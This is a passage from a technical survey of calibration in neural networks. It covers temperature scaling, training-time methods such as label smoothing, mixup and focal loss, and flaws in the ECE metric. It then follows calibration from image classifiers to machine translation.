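Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature to calibrate a model. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same kind of scaling factor to test whether a set of yes-or-no forecasts was calibrated. The temperature setting of a language model is the same operation, but people usually choose its value by hand to make the text more or less varied, rather than fitting it to labelled data.

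These are the results for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, with the older correction methods alongside and two new ones, vector and matrix scaling:

| Correction | ECE | Test error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.53% | 27.83% | 1.50 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.26% | 27.83% | 1.04 |
| Vector scaling | 1.32% | 27.82% | 1.05 |
| Histogram binning | 2.66% | 34.78% | 1.44 |
| Isotonic regression | 4.99% | 28.41% | 1.21 |
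| Bayesian Binning into Quantiles | 5.46% | 28.56% | 1.55 |
| Matrix scaling | 25.49% | 38.77% | 2.56 |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, removed more than nine-tenths of the ECE. Histogram binning also reduced the ECE substantially, but it treats each of the 100 categories separately, which can change the predicted category, and here it raised the error rate by seven percentage points. On ImageNet, histogram binning roughly doubled the error of ResNet-152, from 22% to 48%. Temperature scaling cut that model's ECE from 5.48% to 1.86% without reducing its accuracy.

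Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in 10 of the 15 image cases and in none of the four text cases, though it was usually close to the best. On Reuters, where there was little to correct, it raised the ECE from 0.85% to 0.91%.

### Why more parameters did worse

Vector and matrix scaling are more flexible versions of temperature scaling. Vector scaling gives each category its own multiplier and shift. Matrix scaling replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus a shift, so it can learn, for instance, that a high score for "wolf" should lower the probability of "dog". Temperature scaling is a special case of both, so with unlimited held-out data neither could have a higher log loss than temperature scaling.

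The held-out sets were small, however. With K categories, matrix scaling has K² + K parameters, which comes to 10,100 for CIFAR-100, and Guo and colleagues had 5,000 images to fit them on. Matrix scaling overfitted those images and raised the network's calibration error by 11 points. On the 200 bird species, with 40,200 parameters and 2,897 images, it raised the ECE from 9.19% to 21.13%. On ImageNet, where it would need about a million parameters, the fitting never converged. On CIFAR-10, where ten categories require only 110 parameters, it worked nearly as well as temperature scaling, cutting ResNet-110's ECE from 4.6% to 1.0%.

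Vector scaling, with 200 parameters on CIFAR-100, learned nearly the same multiplier for every category, so it was almost identical to temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues concluded that miscalibration in networks is "intrinsically low dimensional". This fits their explanation, because enlarging the weights increases the size of all the logits together. They also predicted that any correction with tens of thousands of parameters would overfit a small validation set, even with regularisation.

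That prediction was too pessimistic. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) first fits a single temperature and then allows departures from it, with separate penalties on the multipliers, the shifts and the influence of one class on another. The penalties weaken as the held-out set grows, so the method stays close to temperature scaling when data is scarce and can correct distortions that a single temperature can't when there is more. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments on tables and images, ranked this method first on average for problems with more than two classes. On the image problems it beat a randomly chosen rival about 95% of the time by Brier score. Plain matrix scaling still overfitted and barely improved on temperature scaling. The same group designed both the method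 and the benchmark, which is a reason for some caution, although they have published the data and code. The benchmark doesn't include language models.

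## Can training itself prevent overconfidence?

Temperature scaling corrects a network's confidence after training, but several groups tried to prevent overconfidence during training. The usual targets are 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others, so training always rewards a little more confidence. To counter this, researchers have changed the targets, the loss and the training images. They have also averaged the outputs of several networks.

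### Penalties on confidence and softer targets

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, added a penalty for confident predictions to the log loss. They measured confidence by entropy, H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, which is zero when a network puts all its probability on one category and highest when it divides the probability evenly. If the network gives the correct category a probability of p_y, the loss becomes

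loss = −log p_y − β H(p),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The choice of β matters a great deal. With ten categories and β = 1, the loss on a training example is lowest when the correct category gets a probability of only 0.48. With β = 0.1 the best value is 0.9996, hardly different from ordinary training. Pereyra and colleagues settled on 1 for handwritten digits and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. They were after accuracy and did not measure calibration. The penalty cut the CIFAR-10 error from 7.04% to 6.77%, but it gave no improvement when they also trained on altered copies of the images.

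Label smoothing changes the targets instead. Szegedy and colleagues had introduced it to improve the accuracy of image classifiers. With K categories and a smoothing strength a, the target for category k becomes

yₖ(1 − a) + a/K,

where yₖ is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the rest. For K = 10 and a = 0.1, the target is 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 for the correct category and 0.01 for each of the others. A network that matches these targets has a loss of 0.50. If it raises its confidence to 0.999, the loss goes up to 0.82, whereas with ordinary targets the same change would lower the loss from 0.094 to 0.001. Training therefore stops enlarging the logits once the correct one is about 4.5 above the others.

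Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, measured how label smoothing affects calibration. For a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, smoothing with *a* = 0.05 cut the ECE from 15.0% to 2.4%, while temperature scaling of the network trained without smoothing cut it to 2.1%. For another network on ImageNet, smoothing cut the ECE from 7.1% to 3.5% and temperature scaling cut it to 2.2%, though Müller and colleagues had done little tuning of *a* in that experiment.

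Pereyra and colleagues point out that label smoothing and the confidence penalty both penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's prediction and an even split, but in opposite directions. The label-smoothing penalty grows without limit as any category's probability approaches zero, but the confidence penalty can change the loss by at most β log K, so a weak one still allows a probability of 0.9996.

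### Mixup

Mixup creates new training examples by blending pairs of old ones. If xᵢ and xⱼ are two images and yᵢ and yⱼ their targets, the new example is

x = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ, y = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ.

With λ = 0.7, mixing a cat image with a dog image gives one that is 70% cat and 30% dog, with targets of 0.7 and 0.3. The computer draws a new λ at random each time. A small value of the setting α leaves most images almost unmixed, while a large value produces many half-and-half blends.

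In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) gave two reasons why mixup might help calibration. The network almost never sees the same image twice, so it has less chance to memorise its training set, and most of its targets are soft, meaning below 1. To separate the two effects, they blended the images but gave each blend the full label of whichever image made up more of it. These networks did not get full mixup's calibration benefit, which suggests that soft targets are essential. The calibration error of the mixup networks showed no upward trend even after 1,000 epochs.

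The strength of mixup also has to suit the network. These are the ECEs that Thulasidasan and colleagues report for an 18-layer ResNet:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 10% | 9.1% |
| Label smoothing, a = 0.1 | 8.9% | 6.6% |

With ordinary training, the network was already fairly well calibrated, and strong mixup made it underconfident. Label smoothing did the same on CIFAR-10. The label-smoothed network was right 95.5% of the time, so overconfidence could account for at most 4.5 points of its 8.9% calibration error, and the rest came from underconfidence. On other networks and datasets, mixup, label smoothing and the confidence penalty generally improved calibration.

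Training on more varied images may help for a more general reason. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) found that networks trained with log loss are nearly always well calibrated on their own training examples. On new examples, the ECE rose by no more than the error rate did. Anything that narrows the gap between training and test error, such as more data or heavier augmentation, should therefore limit miscalibration too. The main experiments used a two-category task, cars against trucks, and the researchers say the rule isn't universal.

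### Focal loss

Focal loss, which came from object detection, gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies well. If p is the probability of the correct category, the loss is

−(1 − p)^γ log p.

With γ = 3, the factor in front of the logarithm is 0.51 when p is 0.2 and 0.001 when p is 0.9. Mukhoti and colleagues calculated that updates to the network's last layer are about 1.3 times as large as with ordinary log loss at p = 0.1, 0.4 times as large at p = 0.5 and 0.004 times as large at p = 0.9. The network therefore learns quickly from examples it gets wrong, while those it gets right do little to enlarge its weights further. In their experiments, the last-layer weights of the focal-loss networks started out larger than those of the ordinary network and ended up smaller. With a γ of 7 or more, the updates almost vanish when p is still around 0.5, and training fails. They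 chose γ = 5 for examples with p below 0.2 and γ = 3 for the rest.

With this schedule, the ECE of a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 fell from 17.5% to 4.5%, and its accuracy didn't change. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, ECE fell from 15.3% to 1.8%.

However, focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. With two categories, if the true probability of one is 0.9, the expected loss for γ = 3 is lowest when the network reports about 0.65. Focal loss therefore pushes the network towards underconfidence, which helps as long as it roughly cancels the overconfidence from overfitting. On a set of film reviews, a fixed γ of 3 overcorrected and raised the ECE from 7.4% to 16.1%. The best temperature for that network was 0.5, a sign of underconfidence.

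### Deep ensembles

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed training several copies of a network with a proper scoring rule and combining their predictions. They also tried adversarial training, which adds inputs with small changes designed to mislead the network. The copies start from different random weights, so they make partly different mistakes. If four networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.04 for the same photograph, the average is 0.74, which reflects their disagreement. The average stays high when the networks agree. The main drawback is the computation needed to train and run several networks, and researchers have developed versions that need less by having the copies share most of their weights.

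Averaging can make calibrated forecasters underconfident, as DeGroot and Fienberg noticed in weather forecasts. Ensembles should therefore help most when their members are overconfident. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues ran into this problem when they combined ensembles with mixup in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020). They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and mixup improved the accuracy but worsened the ECE of all three kinds of ensemble they tried. A single network trained with mixup was already somewhat underconfident, and an ensemble of such networks was more so. Label smoothing also harmed the calibration of ensembles on CIFAR-10, especially with a smoothing coefficient of 0.2 or more.

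Their remedy was to apply mixup only to the categories on which the ensemble was overconfident, checking after every epoch. Cats and dogs, which are hard to tell apart, got mixup in more than 80% of the epochs, and cars and ships in less than 10%. On the CIFAR datasets, this cut the ECE of one kind of ensemble to less than a fifth of its value with ordinary mixup, and accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points. The problem was much smaller on ImageNet, where ordinary mixup raised the ensemble's ECE only from 2.0% to 2.1% and the selective version lowered it to 1.5%. Other ways of combining augmentation with ensembles can also work. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) reports better calibration and accuracy from giving each member a different augmentation and mixing in some unaltered images.

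### Is it the level of confidence or the information in it?

A developer can also train a network in the ordinary way and apply temperature scaling afterwards, so the useful comparison is between methods after temperature scaling. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, made that comparison on four datasets, with these ECEs before and after scaling:

| Dataset | Ordinary log loss | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
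|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03% → 0.72% | 1.84% → 1.35% | 1.01% → 0.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43% → 0.95% | 2.72% → 2.54% | 3.00% → 1.39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53% → 1.35% | 2.27% → 1.37% | 2.34% → 2.14% |
| 20 News | 20.82% → 3.11% | 5.85% → 5.22% | 3.82% → 3.77% |

Ordinary training gave the worst calibration before scaling and the best after it, except on 20 News, where a penalty on the size of the logits did better after scaling. Ordinary training's lead over label smoothing on CIFAR-100 was too small to matter.

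Wang and colleagues explain this by saying that the training-time methods only match the network's average confidence to its accuracy. When they trained on larger parts of CIFAR-10, accuracy rose and each method worked best at a lower strength, as expected if the methods work by lowering average confidence by the right amount. They argue that in the process the network loses information about which examples are hard.

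As an extreme example, suppose an ordinary network sorts images into two categories. Its confidence is 0.997 on easy images and 0.88 on hard ones, but its accuracy is 95% and 73%. A temperature of 2 lowers the confidences to 0.95 and 0.73, which match the accuracies, so the ECE becomes zero. Now suppose a heavily regularised network has the same accuracy on each group but gives every image a confidence of 0.84. If the groups are equally large, its ECE is also zero, but no temperature can recover the difference between easy and hard images.

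Müller and colleagues had already found that label smoothing removes useful information from the logits. It packs the training examples of each category into a tight cluster, equally far from all the other categories, so the logits no longer show which poodles look most like some other animal. Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one's outputs, depends on such differences. On handwritten digits, training the large network with smoothing reduced its error from 0.67% to 0.59% but raised the small network's error from 0.74% to 0.91%.

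The case against label smoothing is stronger than the case against focal loss. Mukhoti and colleagues had also reported results after temperature scaling, for 11 combinations of network and dataset. They found label smoothing worse than ordinary training in all 11, as Wang and colleagues would expect, but focal loss with their schedule was better in all 11, though sometimes by very little. The two groups may disagree about focal loss because they chose γ differently. Wang and colleagues picked the value that gave the lowest test ECE before scaling and kept it for the comparison after scaling. Their focal-loss networks also lost 4 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 14 on 20 News, while the networks Mukhoti and colleagues trained lost almost none.

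Changes to training can also make a network's confidence more informative. Mukhoti and colleagues tested whether networks trained on CIFAR-10 were less certain about house numbers, which they had never seen, than about familiar images. For a 110-layer ResNet, the AUROC for telling the two apart was 0.62 with ordinary training, 0.60 after temperature scaling and 0.97 with focal loss. Label smoothing gave 0.69 on that network, but on a Wide ResNet it lowered the AUROC from 0.97 to 0.85. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu et al., 2023) found most calibration methods "useless or harmful" for catching a network's mistakes by filtering out its low-confidence predictions.

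Wang and colleagues tried the opposite of focal loss, which made networks more overconfident than ordinary training did. In some cases these networks were better calibrated after correction. They conclude that developers should design training and correction together, and shouldn't worry about overconfidence that the correction can remove.

### A retest on language models

That advice depends on the developer having held-out data similar to the cases the model will face. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, retested several of these methods on four language models with seven or eight billion weights, all already trained as assistants. They measured each model's confidence on multiple-choice questions from the probabilities it gave the answer letters. When the tuning and test questions came from the same collection, temperature scaling gave ECEs of 2.2%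 to 5.9%. Label smoothing gave 5.0% to 19.0% and had the lower ECE on only one of the four models.

Temperature scaling was much less reliable when the researchers tuned on general instructions and tested on the multiple-choice questions. It lowered the ECE of two models and raised that of the other two, in one case from 17.8% to 25.1%. An entropy penalty of fixed strength lowered the ECE of three models but cut the accuracy of one of them from 59.8% to 44.2%. Jin and colleagues' own method fits a multiplier and a shift for each token to raise entropy while continuing to train the model on the task. It had the lowest ECE on three of the four models, though results for two models varied noticeably between runs.

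Label smoothing made calibration much worse on open-ended questions. The researchers trained models on one set of factual questions, tested them on another, and measured confidence by how often a model's repeated answers had the same meaning. Calibration error was 5% to 14% for the unmodified models and 30% to 100% after training with label smoothing. A model can reach 100% only by giving wrong answers with complete confidence.

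## Are deep networks inherently overconfident?

In 2017, Guo and colleagues linked overconfidence to practices that were spreading through the field, such as building larger networks and using less weight decay. If those practices were the cause, each generation of networks should have been worse calibrated than the last. Later researchers found that overconfidence was worse on some data than Guo and colleagues had reported, that the usual way of measuring it was flawed, and that some of the largest and most accurate networks of 2021 showed little overconfidence.

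### Calibration on shifted data

Guo and colleagues tested their networks on images of the same kind as the training images. In use, a network's inputs can differ from its training data because photographs are blurred, products are new or habits have changed. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues measured how such distribution shift affects calibration. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They also trained a network on the Criteo dataset to predict clicks on online advertisements, and simulated shift by replacing some of its inputs with random values.

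The study compared ordinary training with several alternatives, including dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and averages the predictions over many such runs. The table gives the median ECE over all shifted versions of each dataset, with the upper quartile in brackets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 12.7% (28.8%) | 10.2% (16.4%) | 9.7% (13.5%) |
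| Temperature scaling | 4.9% (18.0%) | 7.2% (12.9%) | 11.3% (14.9%) |
| Dropout | 3.4% (17.4%) | 4.3% (10.9%) | 8.5% (11.6%) |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7% (11.0%) | 3.2% (5.3%) | 10.0% (14.1%) |

Accuracy and calibration got worse with every method as the shift grew. Temperature scaling still helped on the distorted images, but much less than on undistorted ones, and it did harm on the advertisements. This is because the temperature is a single number fitted on familiar data. Suppose the temperature brings a network's average confidence to 0.93 on clean images, where the network is right 93% of the time. If blurring then cuts the accuracy to 60% but the confidence only to 0.80, the network is overconfident by 20 points.

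Ensembles performed best under strong distortion, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. To check whether the ensembles did better only because they had more weights, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network, but this did not improve its calibration.

Calibration was even worse on entirely new kinds of data. In one test, the researchers trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then mixed in sequences from 60 other classes. Even with the best method, predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

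These results show that good calibration on familiar data doesn't guarantee good calibration on other data. But all the networks were of the older type, trained from scratch on one dataset, so the results don't show whether every deep network's calibration would worsen this quickly.

### Doubts about the yardstick

In 2019, researchers also questioned the ECE itself, because its bins can hide errors. Suppose a bin holds two equal groups of predictions, one with 0.85 confidence and 95% accuracy, the other with 0.95 confidence and 85% accuracy. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although each group's confidence is off by ten percentage points. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) measured a higher calibration error on ImageNet when they used more bins. Their check on CIFAR-10 was inconclusive because both the test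 set and the calibration error were smaller.

Using more bins creates a different problem because each bin holds fewer predictions. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 25 predictions with 0.8 confidence, its accuracy will typically differ from 80% by about six points through chance alone. The ECE counts that gap as miscalibration.

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, showed that this second bias depends on accuracy. Let A be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let C be the confidence. For the version of ECE that squares the gaps, chance adds on average

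(1/nᵢ) × (Var(A) + Var(C) − 2 Cov(A, C))

to the squared gap in a bin of nᵢ predictions. Var(A) is 0.25 when half the answers are right and 0.09 when 90% are, so a less accurate model gets a larger penalty. The effect can reverse a conclusion. Across a set of ResNets that the researchers had already corrected with temperature scaling, ECE and error rate lay close to a straight line, but the line sloped up or down depending on the number of bins.

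The choice of bins can also change which correction method looks best. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) ranked correction methods for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. The rankings were more consistent when the bins were equally filled (mean rank correlation 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when they were equally wide, as in the usual ECE (0.37).

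These faults don't overturn the main 2017 result. ResNet-110's ECE of 16.53% came from 15 bins and 10,000 test images, so chance can add at most about 1.5 points, and cancellation within bins would have made the figure too low. But a difference of about a point between two networks may come more from the binning than from the networks, and many later comparisons depend on differences of that size.

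### The 2021 comparison

Minderer and colleagues at Google measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families, each made up of one design and training recipe in several sizes. They tested the models on 40,000 ImageNet photographs and on shifted versions of ImageNet, and used another 10,000 photographs to fit temperatures. To guard against the problems with ECE, they repeated the analysis with other bins, the Brier score and log loss, and found much the same relationships between families.

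Two of the best-calibrated families don't use convolutions, the sliding filters on which earlier image networks relied. A Vision Transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. An MLP-Mixer consists only of plain fully connected layers. Both were highly accurate and better calibrated than the networks Guo and colleagues had tested. A third family, BiT, also did well, although its models are ResNets, the type of network that had been poorly calibrated in 2017. The BiT models were trained first on a large labelled collection of images (pretraining) and then on ImageNet (fine-tuning).

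Differences between model families remained after temperature scaling. Vision Transformers were better calibrated than BiT models of the same accuracy, while two other convolutional families were worse calibrated than BiT. One of these was pretrained without labels, and the other, ResNeXt-WSL, was pretrained on social media images with hashtags as labels.

The comparison also included CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with the text that accompanies them. It can classify photographs without ImageNet training by picking the category name that best matches each one. Minderer and colleagues found it well calibrated for its accuracy. They tested only two versions, one built on a ResNet and one on a Vision Transformer, so this is weak evidence about similar models.

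In most families, larger models still had a slightly higher ECE on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Between a smaller Vision Transformer and a larger one, for example, the ECE rose from 1.0% to 1.7%, while the error rate fell from 19.4% to 11.8%. ResNeXt-WSL was the exception, as its larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated.

On distorted images, the effect of size reversed in most families. Calibration worsened for all models as distortion increased, but more slowly for larger models, and more slowly for Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers than for other families. The families that best combined accuracy and calibration on ImageNet also did so on three more natural kinds of shift: newly collected photographs; drawings and sculptures of the same objects; and photographs chosen because a ResNet had misclassified them.

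This seems to contradict Ovadia and colleagues, who found that good calibration on familiar data was a poor guide to calibration under shift. But they mostly compared ways of training or correcting the same network, while Minderer and colleagues compared different network designs. Temperature scaling can improve a network's calibration on clean images without fixing it on blurred ones, whereas a different design may change both.

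The researchers also tested whether more pretraining data explained the good results. They compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the ECE was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% for the smallest model and 2.72%, 3.11% and 2.36% for a larger one, with no clear trend. More data made the models more accurate. Longer pretraining with the same amount of data also made them more accurate, but slightly worse calibrated.

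Minderer and colleagues speculated that architecture was a major factor in the differences between families, since neither size nor pretraining accounted for them. This is the weakest part of the study, because the families also differed in how their developers had trained them, and the researchers didn't isolate the effect of architecture by training a convolutional and a non-convolutional network in the same way.

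Their advice to practitioners has better support. They considered a system that can refuse to answer, for a fixed penalty, when its confidence is low. In every family they examined, the larger and more accurate model had a lower total penalty than the smaller, better-calibrated one unless the system refused most cases. For the two BiT models they compared in most detail, this held until the system refused about 70% of cases. A gain of seven or eight points in accuracy outweighed an increase of less than one point in ECE.

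### Why some networks are calibrated and others are not

The rule that Carrell and colleagues found, by which the gap between training and test error limits miscalibration, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on architecture. It rests on a split of the ECE on new data into two parts:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

The first part is close to zero, and the rule limits the second, which they call the calibration generalization gap. A network that gets 20% of its training images and 21% of new ones wrong should therefore have an ECE of about one point at most, even though it isn't very accurate. A network that gets 0% of its training images and 28% of new ones wrong could have an ECE as high as 28 points. The rule doesn't predict how far below the limit a network's ECE will be.

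The clearest evidence comes from a small Vision Transformer trained for 100 epochs on the same 10,000 images to tell cars from trucks. Early on it was well calibrated, with an ECE below 5% even though its test error was above 20%. Then its training error began to fall below its test error, and it started giving most of its predictions a confidence of 0.9 or more. By the end, its ECE was close to its test error. The two must converge if such training goes on long enough, because a network that gives every prediction a confidence of 1 has an ECE equal to its error rate.

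Carrell and colleagues trained the same Vision Transformer design on new images in every epoch, and its ECE on test images stayed low throughout training. A Vision Transformer can therefore be well or badly calibrated, depending on how much training data it has relative to its capacity. They found the same upper limit with ResNets, MLP-Mixers and other designs. These results are evidence against the ideas that architecture alone determines calibration and that deep networks are inherently overconfident. However, the experiments used small synthetic images and no data augmentation.

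Błasiok and colleagues supply the theory for the part of the argument that concerns new data. Their exact result, that a model is calibrated when no remapping of its outputs can lower a proper loss, allows any remapping at all, including jagged ones that no real network would learn. They therefore proved a second version that allows only gentle adjustments, in which the amount added to a prediction never changes faster than the prediction itself. Let the gap be the most that such an adjustment can lower the model's average squared error. Then

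(smooth calibration error)² ≤ gap

The smooth calibration error measures how closely a model's errors follow a smooth function of its predictions, and it requires no binning. If the best gentle adjustment of the predictions would lower the squared error by only 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. Conversely, a nearly calibrated model has little to gain from such an adjustment.

Błasiok and colleagues use this result, informally, to explain the difference between generations. The image classifiers of 2017 fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so an adjustment that would have helped on new images would not have lowered the training loss. Newer models learn from so much data that adjustments which help on new images nearly always lower the training loss too.

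The BiT results fit this account less well, because 200 times more pretraining data did not change the ECE. Two possible reasons are that all the BiT models finished training on the same ImageNet photographs, and that Minderer and colleagues reported the ECEs after temperature scaling, which removes the general overconfidence that overfitting produces.

### Do larger models still do worse?

The part of the 2017 claim that has held up best is that larger models within a family are worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues' experiments with depth and width support it, as does the similar but much smaller trend that Minderer and colleagues found on familiar data. The ResNeXt-WSL models and the reversal under shift are evidence against it. Theory doesn't predict that calibration worsens steadily with size either. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté,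 Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) analysed a simple two-layer network whose first layer stays random. As weights were added, the network's calibration followed a curve like "double descent", in which a model's error rises and then falls again as the model grows.

Some more recent image models are underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer networks (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with a ResNet, a Vision Transformer and a Swin Transformer. On ImageNet, the newer three were more accurate, but they were underconfident and had higher ECEs. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for the Vision Transformer.

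Hekler and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. But the trade-off is hard to see after temperature scaling, which cut the ECE to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the Vision Transformer. Most of ConvNeXt's error was general underconfidence, which temperature scaling can correct with a single parameter.

The newer networks also became better calibrated when Hekler and colleagues distorted the images. Minderer and colleagues had already seen this in a family called EfficientNet-NoisyStudent and warned against reading it as robustness. Distortion pushes networks towards overconfidence, so an underconfident network becomes better calibrated at first. Once Minderer and colleagues had corrected the underconfidence, this family's calibration got worse with distortion, as the other families' did. They suspected that label smoothing had caused the underconfidence,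 since no other family they studied had used it. Hekler and colleagues didn't isolate the cause of underconfidence in the newer networks, but mention architecture, pretraining and augmentation as candidates.

For the same reason, temperature scaling can worsen an underconfident network's calibration under distribution shift. It raises the network's confidence, removing the underconfidence that would have helped offset the effect of the shift. Temperature scaling increased EVA's ECE by 1.8 points at the second-strongest level of distortion and by 3.4 points at the strongest.

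Hekler and colleagues got different results with medical images. They fine-tuned four of the designs on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than the two transformers on all four kinds of image, the opposite of what Minderer and colleagues' suggestion about architecture implied. On distorted skin photographs, the newer networks' calibration error rose along with their error rate. Hekler and colleagues concluded that the earlier robustness came from pretraining on huge numbers of similar images, not from the design. They tested only one size of each network, so their study can't test the claim about how size affects calibration within a family.

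Plain overconfidence also persists in recent models. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) covers seven models that reconstruct 3D scenes from photographs and assign a confidence to every pixel. All seven were overconfident wherever the researchers could check, especially where their confidence was highest. When the researchers trained the part of a model that produces the confidence until the loss stopped falling, it was calibrated on the training frames but overconfident on held-out ones, the pattern Carrell and colleagues describe.

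Vision-language models show a similar spread in calibration. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that most of the models it tested were overconfident when they stated their own confidence, but OpenAI's o3 was well calibrated on every task. However, the confidence a model states in its answer can differ from its softmax probability.

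## What changed when networks produced sentences instead of labels?

An image classifier makes one prediction per photograph, and the label it picks is either right or wrong. A translation system makes one prediction per token, based on the source sentence and the tokens already written. Since token probabilities multiply, a 20-token translation with a probability of 0.9 for each token has a probability of only 0.12, even if it is excellent. Other wordings may be just as good, and the probability is split among them all.

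The number of possible sentences grows so fast with length that no system can compare them all. The decoder, the part that writes the output, has to search for a probable one. A researcher can therefore ask whether the token probabilities are calibrated, whether the sentence probabilities are, or whether the model's confidence in the sentence the search returned matches that sentence's quality. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

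### Structured outputs before neural translation

Because nobody can fit a separate correction for every possible output, Kuleshov and Liang (2015), in *Calibrated Structured Prediction*, had the user choose a few events of interest. For a system that reads handwritten words, one event might be that the whole word is right and another that its first letter is right. Forecasts then have to match frequencies only on average over all inputs and chosen events.

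Averaging calibration over positions in a sequence can hide errors, as averaging can in a classifier. If a system always reads the second letter of a word correctly but the first only half the time, a confidence of 0.75 for both is calibrated overall but wrong for each position.

In Kuleshov and Liang's handwriting experiment, the system read 84% of letters correctly but only 45% of words. The words were about eight letters long, so if letter errors were independent, only about 25% of words would have been right. Errors clustered in certain words, so confidence in each letter doesn't determine confidence in the word. To correct the word-level confidence, Kuleshov and Liang trained a small extra model on held-out words to predict whether the whole word was right. Using the gap between the best and second-best readings, this model reduced the squared error from 21.0 to 13.1. Using only the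 word's length and whether it was in a dictionary, which the original system had no access to, it reduced the error to 4.2.

Nguyen and O'Connor (2015), in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, tested several language-processing models. Because most of the confidences were close to 0 or 1, they used bins with equal numbers of predictions, years before others proposed the same for image classifiers. They compared two systems that label each word with its part of speech, both about 88.7% accurate. The hidden Markov model was very underconfident. The conditional random field was overconfident but better calibrated, both overall and on 39 of the 47 labels.

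They also tested a system that decides whether two phrases, such as "Mr. Hussein" and "President Saddam Hussein of Iraq", refer to the same person. Its calibration error was under 1%, so they used it to put error bars on a count of newspaper articles about attacks by particular countries. The single best analysis of each article suggested that the *New York Times* had given different amounts of coverage to attacks by Yugoslavia and by NATO in mid-1999. When the researchers sampled 100 analyses of each article, the two ranges overlapped too much for them to draw a conclusion.

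These methods work on models that can compute the probability of a label at a given position, whatever the rest of the output is. Neural translation systems can't do this in practice because the probability of each token depends on all the earlier ones. Such a probability would also be of little use, since good translations of the same sentence can put the same word in different positions.

### Comparing a model with ten translators

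In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Ott, Auli and colleagues examined how well a translation model's probabilities match the variety of human translations. They had ten translators each translate 500 English sentences into French or German, then compared the results with a convolutional network's output. For French, professional translators judged the network's output about as good as the existing human translation.

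The decoder used beam search, which extends several partial translations at once and keeps only the k most probable at each step. With k = 1, it takes the most probable token every time. Ott and colleagues used a wide beam to collect 200 translations of each French sentence, which together had 22.4% of the model's total probability on average. If the model is calibrated, the human translation should be among the 200 about as often as their total probability implies. This was true for sentences with both high and low totals.

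The model spread the remaining probability too widely. BLEU scores the similarity of two texts from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences they share. Two human translations of the same sentence into French had an average BLEU of 44.5, but two random samples from the model had only 28.6. For German the figures were 32.1 and 24.2. The earlier test couldn't detect this because it measured how often human translations fell outside the set of 200, not whether the model's other sentences resembled them.

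Searching for the most probable sentence can produce the wrong mixture of outputs even when a model's probabilities are right. In one translation experiment, researchers replaced ten words in the training data with one of two invented variants, choosing between the two at a fixed rate. Randomly sampled translations matched that rate, but beam search greatly overused the more common variant. If a variant has a probability of 0.7, a search for the most probable output tends to choose it nearly every time.

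### Why a wider search can make translations worse

*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) reported that widening the beam past a certain point made translations worse, mainly because they became shorter, even though a wider beam finds more probable sentences. Researchers proposed several explanations for the decline.

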